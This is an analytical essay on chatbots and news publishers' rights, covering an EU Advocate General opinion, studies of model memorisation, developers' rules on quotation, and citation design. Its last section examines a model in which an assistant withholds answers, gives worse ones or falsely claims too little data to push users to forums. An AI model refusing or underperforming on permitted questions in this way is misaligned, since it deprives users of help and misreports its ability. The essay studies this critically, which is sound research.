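An Advocate General's opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice, although the judges often follow it. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. The opinion was still the latest step when Fernández Carballo (2026) discussed the case in *Beyond AI News Summaries* on 23 November. After the hearing, Hong of Courthouse News wrote that a judgment would probably come several months after the opinion. The Hungarian court will then apply that judgment to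 the dispute, and courts in other EU countries will have to follow it in similar cases.

### Training and the text and data mining exception

Szpunar advised the court not to answer the two questions about training, because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also concluded that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so Article 15 wouldn't apply even if Google had used the articles for training.

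Article 4 of the same directive makes this second conclusion less obvious. Its exception for text and data mining applies to the press publishers' right, among others, which suggests that lawmakers expected some mining to be an online use. But training need not be an example, since a service that analyses each day's news for its customers also mines text online.

Szpunar still gave his view of training under EU copyright law, while warning that he might refine it in later cases. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 allows copying for this purpose without permission, and Szpunar thinks it usually covers the training of language models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out the two limits he places on it:

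- The developer must have lawful access to the material. It can't collect text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protections.
- The copyright owner must not have opted out. For material online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google's own control, Google-Extended. He would even accept a clause in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

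European law also subjects copyright exceptions to the three-step test. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner's interests. Szpunar found nothing in the test to change his reading of Article 4. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also wrote that copyright doesn't protect against competition as such, which is close to what Judge Alsup decided in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

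A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of training therefore has to opt out in a form that crawlers can read, and it may not be able to tell whether AI companies comply. Szpunar points to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. That summary may be too general to show whether a developer used a particular local newspaper.

At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged the risk that a model could memorise text. Google's lawyer replied that nobody could completely rule it out in a statistical system, but that there was no evidence of it in this case, Hong reports.

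### Copies made during retrieval

Szpunar considers grounding an online use of a press publication, so Article 15 does apply when Gemini fetches an article to answer a question.

Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, and a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, so a publisher may leave its site open only because it wants people to find it. In his Belgian opinion, Szpunar similarly wrote that a service that reuses an article already online carries out a new act, separate from the publisher's decision to post it.

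Grounding can be lawful even when it is an online use. Szpunar would let Google freely make the technical copies that retrieval requires, but only in some circumstances. The copying infringes the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article by getting around a paywall or an effective block on scraping, even if the answer itself is harmless. If the article was open to the chatbot and the answer reports only its facts, the publisher has no claim.

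### When the answer reproduces the article

Under Szpunar's test, an answer reproduces an article if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, and reuses so much of it that the user no longer needs to open the original.

Whether the user still needs the article matters only if the chatbot's answer reuses recognisable expression from it. A user who gets the one fact she wanted no longer needs the article, but the chatbot has taken nothing that belongs to the publisher. A chatbot can also reuse a striking phrase and still leave her with good reason to read the rest. The test limits how much of an article's expression a chatbot may reuse, but it gives publishers no claim over the loss of readers who only wanted the facts.

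Rijo reports that Szpunar doesn't consider paraphrasing a defence by itself, because an answer can tell a story the way an article does without repeating its sentences.

Judges may disagree about what it means to need the original article. Suppose a user asks how the mayor explained the unpaid tax bills, and a chatbot copies the reporter's two sentences about it. The user no longer needs the article for that question, but still needs it for everything else the reporter found. Cornelißen takes the test to mean that nobody has to read the original any more, which would require copying much more of it. This reading fits better with the exclusion for very short extracts, which would achieve little if two copied sentences could infringe whenever they answered a user's question.

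Article 15 also covers making a publication available to the public. Szpunar thinks a chatbot does this if a press article's expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions about that article. An isolated answer that follows the text too closely could be an unlawful copy, but it wouldn't normally meet this condition.

The company that runs the chatbot is responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the company's business model, or if the company hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Szpunar didn't specify which steps would be enough, as Cornelißen points out, but he thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place.

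Google might well win this lawsuit under Szpunar's opinion, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as bad news for the company. Szpunar thought that the dolphin summary, the only example Like Company produced, probably didn't infringe, because Gemini had invented much of it and little was recognisable from the article. An inaccurate summary can therefore be less likely to infringe publishers' rights under Article 15 than a faithful one, even though it misinforms the reader and may embarrass the newspaper.

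### A fact, a paraphrase and a paywall

Suppose the newspaper that discovered the 41 unbilled houses were based in the EU, and a user asked a chatbot what the paper had found.

A newspaper might report, in an article that is free to read, that a town failed to bill 41 of its 60 empty houses. If a chatbot states that fact in an answer, the newspaper has no claim, even if its reporter spent three months on the story and it can prove that thousands of people read the answer and skipped the article.

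The 600-word retelling probably infringes, because it follows the article closely from start to finish. A reader could recognise the article in it and would have little left to learn from the original. The 90-word paragraph built from the reporter's own sentences is harder to judge. Its expression is recognisable, and 90 words may be too many for a very short extract, but the reader would still miss most of the story.

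If the article is behind a paywall and the chatbot gets around it, the operator is liable even if the chatbot gives only the one-line answer, because the infringement is the copy the system made while producing that answer. The newspaper would have to prove how the chatbot got access to the article, which could be difficult if other outlets had reported the finding in open articles, since the chatbot could lawfully have obtained it from them.

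Many disputes could be less clear-cut than those over a bypassed paywall. A newspaper might let Google's search crawler read its paywalled articles so that they appear in search results. If Google then used the same copies to answer questions, it wouldn't have bypassed the paywall, so the newspaper would need another reason to call the access unlawful. A similar problem arises when a crawler ignores a robots.txt file, because compliance is voluntary.

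### Whether publishers can say no

Szpunar argues that his interpretation is fair to both sides. Publishers can block scraping and sue over answers that copy too closely. He says this gives them a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately.

Schrepel, who writes about competition law, objects that a side's bargaining strength depends on what it can do without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can answer from another publisher's articles. Szpunar himself had mentioned the risk to search visibility a few paragraphs earlier, when he rejected the idea of implied consent.

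Schrepel also counted 34 passages in which Szpunar makes a claim about the market, and found no source for 18 of them. Szpunar cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined negotiations between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel accepts that several of the unsourced claims are standard and that a missing source doesn't make a claim wrong.

Axel Springer's quick retreat over snippets and Google's test of removing news in Europe both support Schrepel's argument about bargaining power. A publisher can strengthen its position by having exclusive facts or acting jointly with others, but a website with an article about dolphins has very little power over Google.

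This objection weakens Szpunar's claim that the result is balanced, but not his definition of copying, since whether an answer copies an article doesn't depend on who would win a negotiation. When an answer contains only facts, a publisher can't sue over the wording and can protect itself only by blocking the chatbot. If blocking also reduces its search traffic, it may not be worthwhile unless competition regulators make Google separate blocking the chatbot from appearing in search.

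Szpunar also suggested that chatbot answers might complement the press rather than replace it. The rise in Reddit comments after AI Overviews arrived is consistent with this, but Agarwal and Sen measured an overall loss of clicks, which gives publishers good reason to doubt that answers will usually help them. According to Schrepel, the only such measurement in the opinion is a zero-click figure from a marketing site, which Google disputes.

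### The case for caution

Before Szpunar gave his opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged the court to be careful. It worried that judges might misunderstand a fast-moving technology, including how retrieval differs from training, and so define "online use" badly. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a "rash decision" could push Europe towards an economy in which large, non-European companies license content and sell AI as a service. Creators might still have no say over the use of their work and receive little of the money.

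Szpunar's test partly addresses this concern, because it would let a small European company build a chatbot that reports facts from open news sites without buying a licence from each one. The company would still have to respect technical blocks and take steps to stop its answers from following articles too closely, and both are easier for Google. If many publishers closed their sites to everyone except paying partners, the small company could still be in the position the scholars fear.

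Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) argues that even legally correct answers to the Hungarian court's questions would leave copyright owners without a coherent way to get paid. Under Szpunar's approach to factual answers, for example, a newspaper can't charge for the right to repeat a fact, because everyone may already repeat it.

### Substitution under European and American law

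Substitution comes up at different stages of a case in European and American law. American judges consider it under the fourth fair use factor, after a publisher has shown copying and the AI company has raised that defense. Szpunar considers it earlier, to decide whether the answer reproduces the article at all.

| | European Union, under Szpunar's test | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What substitution helps decide | Whether the answer infringes | Whether fair use excuses the copying |
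| What judges ask | Does a reader of this answer still need the article? | Would such copying, if widespread, harm the market for the article? |
| Main evidence | The answer compared with the article | The same comparison, plus sales, licence fees and users' behaviour |
| Factual answer from an open article | No infringement | No infringement by the answer, but the internal copy may need a fair use defence |

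The American test covers more kinds of harm, including lost licence fees. Judges can also count internal copying against a company that used it to build a competing product, as the Third Circuit did with Ross. Szpunar's test has no similar rule for a chatbot that reads open articles and reports only their facts, even if it competes with the newspaper. If the Court of Justice agrees with him, that chatbot's answers will be legally safer in Europe than in an American court that follows the Ross ruling.

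Close paraphrases could be riskier in Europe than in the United States. An American judge might accept Diab's argument that a chatbot is transformative because it compares sources and answers follow-up questions. Under Szpunar's test, these features help only if they make the article less recognisable in the answer or leave the reader with a reason to open it. A European publisher also wouldn't need to prove that its traffic had fallen, since a judge could compare the answer with the article.

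## Writing answers that inform and still leave a reason to visit the source

Copyright law leaves AI developers many ways to have an assistant answer a question. An assistant that has read a newspaper's investigation could restate nearly all of its facts in new words, or it could state only the fact the user asked for, name the newspaper and mention what else the article covers. Both versions answer the user's question, but the second gives her more reason to open the article.

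### How much to restate, and in what order

The woman who inherited her mother's house needs to know whether she owes the new tax, when she must file the form, and whether any exception applies to her. She probably doesn't need the vote count or the speeches against the tax. If the assistant leaves those out, she finishes sooner and the newspaper's article still has details she hasn't read.

Some evidence suggests that restating less of a source preserves visits to it. On the Swiss news aggregator that Dellarocas and colleagues studied, readers were less likely to open an article the more information the aggregator gave about it. But those readers were browsing the news, and someone with a specific question may stop once she has the answer, whether it takes 20 words or 200. An answer's length is therefore a poor guide to whether it will replace a visit to the source.

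Anthropic has recently pushed Claude towards shorter answers, though for the user's sake. In the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation, Anthropic asks for responses that are "focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person" (*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026, version dated 1 September). Claude should give a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation. The 9 November prompt in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same instruction. This instruction would help sources only when users want more than the summary gives them.

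A user with a question usually wants the answer first, but a reporter may order an article to tell a story. She may open with a struggling widow, for example, and hold back a developer's name until halfway through. Following the article's order makes the reply slower to use and copies some of the reporter's craft, and it can add legal risk even if no sentence matches the original. Recipes and instructions are an exception because their steps have to come in sequence.

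### Quotation and unintended copying

Users sometimes need a source's exact words. If a mayor denies knowing about unpaid tax bills, the wording may matter later, and a paraphrase could make the denial sound firmer or weaker than it was. The same goes for a clause in a tax ordinance. But quoting a reporter's best paragraph tells the user little more than a plain account of the facts would, and it takes from the newspaper the part of the article that nobody else could have supplied.

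Models also copy text without being asked. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened with ordinary requests, such as writing a tutorial or a film review. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight words.

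Such matches made up 7% to 15% of the text, depending on the model. Requests to explain or inform produced at least three times as much matching text as requests for creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Assistants also explain and inform when they answer search questions.

Many of the matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. But memorization seems to explain a good part of the rest. When the models wrote news articles about events from before the end of their training, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. People who wrote stories and explanations for the same prompts typically had no matches.

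Very long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest examples were mostly computer code, though Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

Aerni and colleagues then tested whether instructions could reduce the copying. Anthropic's standard prompt for Claude at the time, which didn't mention originality, reduced it slightly. A prompt that specifically discouraged copying reduced it more, cutting the average for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to about 6% and the averages for the GPT and Claude models by at least three percentage points. Some answers still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters, or about 100 words.

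All of these models are now obsolete, so the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to how much today's models copy. A more lasting finding is that an instruction can reduce average copying without preventing the worst cases.

The study also measured copying from memory and did not count text that already appeared in the user's prompt. A grounded assistant has the whole article in its prompt, so it could copy much more, or less, than the study found. Grounding makes copying easier to catch, because software can compare a draft answer with the retrieved article and reject any long match, though it would still miss a close paraphrase.

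### Rules that developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules about copying. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Its 27 October 2025 edition requires the assistant to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still under copyright, and the model declines to give them in full but offers an analysis of the song's themes. In another, a user asks to see a 2020 news article about COVID, and the model replies that it can't bypass paywalls and asks what the user wants to know about that period.

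In both replies, the assistant protects the work but doesn't tell the user where to find the original. It doesn't bypass the newspaper's paywall, but the newspaper gains no reader because the assistant offers to supply the information itself.

OpenAI allows the model to summarise or translate restricted material that a user pastes into the conversation, but not to fetch such material using a title or web address. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little new access from a summary. The rule on creators appears among the rules for restricted content, so this exception probably covers pasted articles. The exception also makes sense for sources, because a user who can paste an article has usually visited the page already.

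OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises. In October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired most of its detailed style guidance.

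Anthropic's rule for Claude Fable 5.1 is stricter about quotation. Under it, "Claude does not reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles", even in part, except for lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Claude also refuses reworded requests for the same text and offers to describe or analyse the work instead. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic added the rule within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and doubts that this was a coincidence.

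Read literally, the rule could stop Claude from quoting a mayor's denial from a news article, which would leave the user worse off without bringing the newspaper any visits. Anthropic's November prompt for Claude Opus 5 doesn't include the rule. Opus 5 may still avoid copying freely, because a developer can also discourage copying through training or unpublished instructions.

Some of the most relevant instructions seem to be unpublished. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its instructions, the model described separate blocks of text on web search and citations that aren't in the published prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, so this is weak evidence by itself. But PPC Land's *Claude AI system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms* describes leaked search instructions that limit quotations to fewer than 15 words. One stated reason is to "avoid harming copyright holders".

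A 15-word limit on quotations lets an assistant quote a mayor's denial but not a reporter's best paragraph, so it serves both users and sources better than a ban on quoting. Even a published rule may not apply to every product built on the same model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to these prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API other companies use to build products with Claude.

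### Naming, linking and getting the citation right

An assistant can name a source in the sentence ("the Gazette found that...") or attach a small link that shows the name only if the user taps it. Naming the source in the sentence adds only two or three words and helps the user judge the claim. She might trust a newspaper's finding about a developer's unpaid taxes more than the developer's own press release. The newspaper also gets some recognition even if she doesn't click.

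The assistant also has to choose which source to name. If a dozen sites have rewritten the Gazette's story, linking to one of them gives the credit and any visits to a site that did none of the reporting. It also gives the user a worse page for checking the claim, because the rewritten version may contain new mistakes. This is already a risk because assistants cite many AI-generated pages.

Links inside AI answers bring few visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If this share applies to the outside clicks in the April draft, the links brought roughly 30 visits per 1,000 searches that showed an Overview, while the Overview took away about 230. To replace those lost visits, clicks on the links would have to rise to about 260, between eight and nine times their current level, without drawing any from the ordinary results below.

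Better design could still recover some of the loss. Agarwal and Sen suggest making source links much more prominent and testing layouts that still give users a useful way to reach the original pages. They also argue that designers of a remedy should ask whether people are likely to use the links, not just whether the links exist. Position may matter as much as appearance, since Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page. However, their experiment showed or hid whole Overviews, so it didn't measure how many extra visits a larger link would bring.

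Links placed directly after the claims they support are easier to check than a list at the end, where the user has to guess which page supports which sentence. But this helps only if the cited page supports the claim. In Xu and colleagues' check of AI Overviews, about 4% of claims conflicted with the cited page. If the conflicts were spread evenly, an Overview with five claims would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one. Conflicts probably cluster in some answers, so fewer Overviews would be affected, but each of those would contain more conflicts.

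A wrong citation may lead a user to believe something false because a newspaper's name is beside it, and the newspaper may get the blame for a claim it never made. If the user clicks the link and can't find the claim, she has wasted the visit and has less reason to trust the next link. Quotations carry a similar risk. Aerni and colleagues found that the 2024 models often reproduced real quotations from memory, but credited some to the wrong source or to nobody.

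### Saying what the source adds

Most links in AI answers give users no reason to follow them. An assistant could add a reasoned pointer, which is a link with a short note on what the source includes that the answer leaves out. For example, it could replace "Read more at the Gazette" with "The Gazette lists all 60 addresses, so you can look up a particular house," so that the user can decide whether a visit is worth her time.

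The evidence for such pointers is indirect. Chiou and Tucker's study of Associated Press stories and Zhang and colleagues' study of Reddit both suggest that people will leave a summary when they expect to find more elsewhere. Neither study tested whether telling them what they would find makes them more likely to go.

PPC Land lists content that a brief summary can't easily replace: interactive tools, databases that change often, individual reviews, regional coverage and expert analysis. The list is a marketing publication's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a sensible starting point. For instance, a tax calculator can give the woman a figure for her mother's house, while a summary can only explain the rate.

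Anthropic has unintentionally set up a small test of whether people visit the sites an assistant refers them to. Fable 5.1 refuses to give doses for illegal drugs, but it may refer users to three named websites that publish advice on reducing the harm. According to Willison, no earlier published Claude prompt contained an address outside Anthropic's own sites, and he wonders whether visits to the three sites will rise noticeably. Comparing their traffic before and after 1 September would provide useful evidence, but not much about referrals in complete answers, because these users don't get the dose they asked for.

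A pointer also has to be accurate. If the assistant has seen only a search extract, it may point the user to a table that the article doesn't contain. If the article is behind a paywall, the assistant should tell the user before she clicks through to a page she can't read.

### One question answered in four ways

Suppose a newspaper called the Gazette has investigated a town's tax on empty houses, and its article includes a table of all 60 houses and copies of the mayor's emails. A resident hears a rumour that some owners never got a bill and asks an assistant whether it's true.

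The assistant could retell the whole investigation in 600 words, starting with the widow and her cottage, following the Gazette's order and ending with a link. The resident would have to read several paragraphs before learning that the rumour is true, and by the end she would have little reason to open the article. This answer would serve her less well than a short one and do the Gazette the most harm.

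The assistant could instead write a teaser: "The Gazette has published a surprising investigation into this. Open its article to see what it discovered." This would probably bring the Gazette more visits than any other response, but it would withhold the answer to the resident's yes-or-no question.

A third possibility is a direct answer with a bare link: "Yes. The town never billed 41 of the 60 empty houses on its list." This is quick, accurate, and enough if she only wanted to settle an argument. It leaves out who discovered the missing bills, what the mayor says about them, and the fact that she could look up the house next door.

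The fourth answer adds those details and a reason to open the article: "Yes. A Gazette investigation found that the town never billed 41 of the 60 empty houses on its list, and that one developer owns 33 of the 41. The mayor blames a software error. The article has copies of the mayor's emails about the error and a table of all 60 addresses, so you can check a particular house."

The last answer includes the developer's share, even though it may be the article's most striking fact. Leaving it out to make the resident curious would be a milder form of the teaser. The pointer relies on the table and the emails, which would be tedious to reproduce in an answer and she may want to examine herself. The whole answer takes her perhaps ten seconds longer to read than the bare one. If she doesn't care about particular houses, the Gazette still loses her visit, but she knows which newspaper found the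 missing bills.

### How the right answer varies

The same format doesn't suit every question, because sources differ in how much they can add.

| Question | What the answer should give | What the source could add |
|---|---|---|
| What time does the match start? | The time | Nothing, though a link lets the user check it |
| How much fever medicine can I give my two-year-old? | The dose on the product's label and any instruction to ask a doctor | An official copy of the label, for checking the product and its strength |
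| How do I make a lemon cake? | A recipe that works | Photographs of each stage, and comments from people who have made it |
| Which cordless vacuum should I buy? | A recommendation, the main reason for it and the main drawback | Test results, and alternatives for other needs |
| What did the newspaper find out about the tax bills? | The main findings and the mayor's response | The documents, the addresses and how the reporter got them |

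For an urgent medical question, accuracy and speed matter far more than whether the user visits the source. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a detailed procedure for non-prescription children's medicines. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then searches for the product's label, checks it against an official copy and reports the dose. If it can't search or can't find the label, it refers the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor instead of giving a dose from memory.

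This procedure depends closely on one source and may restate exactly what the parent needs from it. That is right here because a loose paraphrase of a dose could hurt a child, and the label doesn't depend on web visits. The referral to a pharmacist is there to prevent mistakes. An assistant shouldn't make a parent click through at two in the morning just to give a medical website more readers.

Recipes are much harder to share fairly. A recipe is useless to a baker without all the quantities and steps, but an answer that includes them can replace a visit to a site that depends on advertising. If a user wants any lemon cake, the assistant can give a standard recipe that many cooks use, and no single site loses much. If she asks for a particular cook's cake, it could describe what is unusual about the recipe and link to the page, where she can also see how thick the batter should look. Some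 users will find this annoying, and they will be right to if the page offers nothing beyond the quantities.

Naming the source helps the user most with product reviews. Companies publish comparison pages that recommend their own products, so someone shopping for a vacuum cleaner needs to know whether anyone actually tested the models. A good answer might say that a named reviewer tested twelve models and preferred one for its battery life, though it was loud. It could then mention that the review recommends a different model for pet hair, which gives a shopper with a dog a reason to open the review. The reviewer may still lose money when shoppers without pets stop at the answer, since many review sites earn a commission only when readers buy through their links.

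A newspaper investigation usually offers readers the most beyond the assistant's answer, because its documents and methods let them judge whether the findings are right. The user benefits from knowing this material exists, even if she trusts the newspaper enough not to check it.

### The cost to the user

One objection is that an assistant shouldn't waste users' time to help a source survive, as it would by padding an answer, teasing the result or forcing a click. The user came for information, and an assistant that puts a publisher's traffic first is no longer working for her. She may also switch to a competitor that answers directly.

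The objection is strongest against teasers. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the unpaid tax bills, and 50 of them would want to read the investigation if they knew what was in it. A teaser that sends everyone to the article makes the other 950 open a page for one fact. At 30 seconds each, they lose about eight hours in total. A pointer that takes five seconds to read takes up about 83 minutes across all 1,000 people, and it can still bring the Gazette the 50 readers who want more. These numbers are invented, but a teaser would waste more time under most plausible ones, unless nearly everyone wanted to read the article.

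Some evidence suggests that extra clicks bother people less than this calculation implies. Hiding Overviews didn't make Agarwal and Sen's participants less satisfied, but the participants didn't know that a summary was missing. The resident who reads a teaser can tell that the assistant is withholding the answer, so she would probably resent the teaser more than an ordinary list of links.

A pointer that gives a reason to visit the source mostly avoids the objection, because the user already has her answer when she reaches it. But pointers can still become padding if they appear in every reply. If every answer about a kick-off time ended by recommending a sports site, people would soon learn to skip the last sentence, even when it led to something worthwhile. An assistant should therefore add a pointer only when the source offers something more that this user is likely to want.

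That condition also limits how much careful writing can help sources. The Gazette offers a table, documents and a reporter's account. But no honest description of CelebrityNetWorth's page would have given someone who only wanted a number a reason to visit, so an assistant could send that person there only by withholding the number.

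## Whether an assistant should hold back answers to keep its sources going

A programmer asks an assistant about an error message from software released last week. The assistant has seen almost nothing about the software, so its answer is little better than a guess. If the programmer had asked on a forum instead, someone might have solved the problem in public, and the assistant could later have learned from the thread. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) considers whether an assistant should turn some questions away so that people take them to forums. This policy, called selective response, includes refusing to answer, giving a worse answer than the assistant could, and claiming to have too little data.

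### How the model works

Taitler and Ben-Porat's model has one assistant, one forum and a new topic about which the assistant knows nothing. Time passes in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The company chooses *x*, the share of the assistant's users who get an answer. If *x* is 1, the assistant answers everyone, and if *x* is 0, it stays silent.
2. The assistant's accuracy, *a*(*D*), rises with *D*, the amount of forum discussion it has learned from. Its value to users is *g* = *a*(*D*) × *x*, because an assistant that often refuses is worth less to them.
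3. Users compare *g* with the forum's value, *s*, which never changes. The share who choose the assistant is e^(β*g*) / (e^(β*g*) + e^(β*s*)), a formula known as a softmax rule. The number β measures how sensitive users are to the difference. If β is close to zero, they split almost evenly, and if it is large, nearly all of them choose the better option.
4. The assistant answers a share *p* of all users, which is *x* times the share who chose it. Everyone else posts on the forum, and this adds 1 − *p* to *D* for the next round.

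The company's revenue in each round depends on *p*, and revenue in later rounds counts for less. Users' welfare is the average value they receive, *pg* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

An assistant that holds back answers loses users now but gains more data to learn from. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that if the assistant answers less in any round, it has more data in every later round and a larger share of users whenever it answers. The proof assumes that accuracy doesn't rise too steeply with data. The result isn't obvious, because a better assistant draws people away from the forum and so gets new data more slowly.

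### Ten rounds with and without silence

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example, accuracy is 1 − e^(−0.3*D*), β is 10 and the forum's value is 0.5. Revenue is the square of the assistant's share, and each round's revenue counts for 10% less than the previous round's. They compare two assistants: one that always answers, and one that stays silent for four rounds and then answers everyone. The table gives values calculated from their formulas for some of the rounds.

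| Round | Assistant's share, always answering | Assistant's share, silent at first | Average value to users, always answering | Average value to users, silent at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The assistant starts with no data, so fewer than 1% of users choose it at first, even when it answers. If it always answers, it has about three units of forum data by round five and an accuracy of 0.59. If it withholds answers for the first four rounds, it has four units and an accuracy of 0.70, which the always-answering assistant doesn't reach until round ten. Withholding answers for those four rounds raises revenue by about 5% and welfare by about 8% over all ten rounds.

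Most of the welfare gain comes from better answers later. Only about 5% comes directly from the first four rounds, when the assistant stays silent. In rounds one to three, the assistant is worse than the forum, so silence spares users bad answers, but this helps them only slightly. In round four, silence hurts users because the assistant would have been better than the forum.

Changing the length of the silence, with the same formulas, shows that the company and its users want different things:

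| Silent rounds | Change in revenue | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +8% | +4% |
| 4 | +5% | +8% |
| 5 | −8% | +11% |

After three silent rounds, the assistant's accuracy would be 0.59, compared with the forum's 0.5. More than half of the 8% welfare gain therefore depends on a fourth round in which the assistant turns away people it could have served better than the forum. The company would rather start answering after three rounds, while users as a group would gain from waiting five.

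The revenue gain also depends heavily on the assumption that revenue grows with the square of the assistant's share, so that doubling the number of users quadruples revenue. Taitler and Ben-Porat justify this by arguing that a large user base attracts disproportionately more investment and partnerships. If revenue rose in proportion to the assistant's share, four silent rounds would cost the company about 15%. A company that charges each subscriber the same monthly fee might be closer to this case.

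### When holding back makes things worse

Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that selective response can raise welfare to almost twice its level under constant answering. But the proof uses an assistant that never becomes useful. With 100 rounds, for instance, the forum is worth 0.01 to users and the assistant never more than 0.0001. Users are so insensitive to the difference that nearly half choose the assistant anyway. The best policy is therefore never to answer, which nearly doubles welfare because people stop using the assistant. The result gives no reason to expect large gains from holding back an assistant that learns quickly.

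They also give examples in which one side loses. In one, the forum is worth 0.7 and there are only five rounds. An assistant that never answers raises welfare from less than 3.3 to 3.5, but earns nothing. In another, the forum is worth only 0.1, and the company earns money only if its share reaches about 0.89. The company does best by withholding answers until the last round. This lowers welfare by about 5%, because users spend four rounds on a poor forum.

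A small improvement in the assistant can also hurt users. If the assistant is still much worse than the forum, extra data draws more people to it even though the forum would serve them better. Taitler and Ben-Porat calculate that this happens when the assistant's value is below roughly *s* − 1.28/β, or 0.37 in the main example. Below that threshold, answering fewer questions helps users in the current round, but the extra data harms them in any later round in which the assistant answers and is still below the threshold. A regulator that ordered a company to hold back for one round could therefore be sure of helping users only if the company also promised to withhold answers until its assistant had passed the threshold.

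### Whether people would go to the forum

The model assumes that everyone the assistant turns away posts on the forum, but some would search the web, ask a colleague or give up. Suppose some users give up in the four silent rounds and get nothing, while the rest post as before. If more than about one in eight gave up, the policy would leave users worse off than if the assistant always answered. If half gave up, welfare would fall by more than a fifth.

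The forum's value in the model also stays at 0.5 however few people use it, which could bias the result in either direction. A real forum gets worse as its experts leave, so an assistant that sends it questions early might prevent a decline that the model leaves out. But if the experts have already gone, the people the assistant turns away will find nobody to help them. Stack Overflow received fewer than 1,000 questions in September 2026, so a company that began holding back answers now might be sending programmers to a much weaker forum than the one its assistant replaced.

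Selective response suits newspapers less well than forums, because someone whom an assistant sends to a newspaper may bring it a little advertising money but does not write an article for it.

### Why a company would not hold back alone

Forum threads are usually public, so a company that loses users by holding back answers can't keep the benefit of the resulting threads to itself. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) notes that AI companies all reuse the same basic training sets derived from public data, such as Common Crawl. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that several assistants might all benefit from fresh data, yet each might keep answering for fear of losing users to the others.

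Their example can be extended to two equally good assistants that learn from the same forum. Users choose among the three options by the same rule. The table shows each company's revenue over the ten rounds.

| | Company B always answers | Company B is silent for four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A always answers** | A 0.68, B 0.68 | A 0.94, B 0.59 |
| **Company A is silent for four rounds** | A 0.59, B 0.94 | A 0.68, B 0.68 |

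Company A and Company B each earn more by answering, whatever the other does. If A holds back alone, it loses about 14% of its revenue and B gains 38%. Holding back alone also does little for the forum, because many of the people A turns away go to B. By round five, the forum has produced about 3.0 units of data, compared with 2.7 if both companies answer and 4.0 if both hold back.

The two companies wouldn't gain from an agreement to stay silent even if they could enforce it, since each earns 0.68 whether both answer or both stay silent. Their users would be about 13% better off with the silence. A shorter silence of three rounds would raise each company's revenue to 0.74 if both kept to it, but a company that broke the agreement would earn 0.77 and leave the other with 0.67. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing to serve their customers less.

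These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the basic problem doesn't. The company that refuses a question loses the user immediately, and its competitors can read whatever the forum produces.

### A legal limit on accuracy

A government could solve the free-rider problem by making every company hold back answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) give a theoretical argument for such a policy in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor has to understand bonds and know when she will need her money. People learn both through the same effort, and the general knowledge they gain adds a little to what the community knows.

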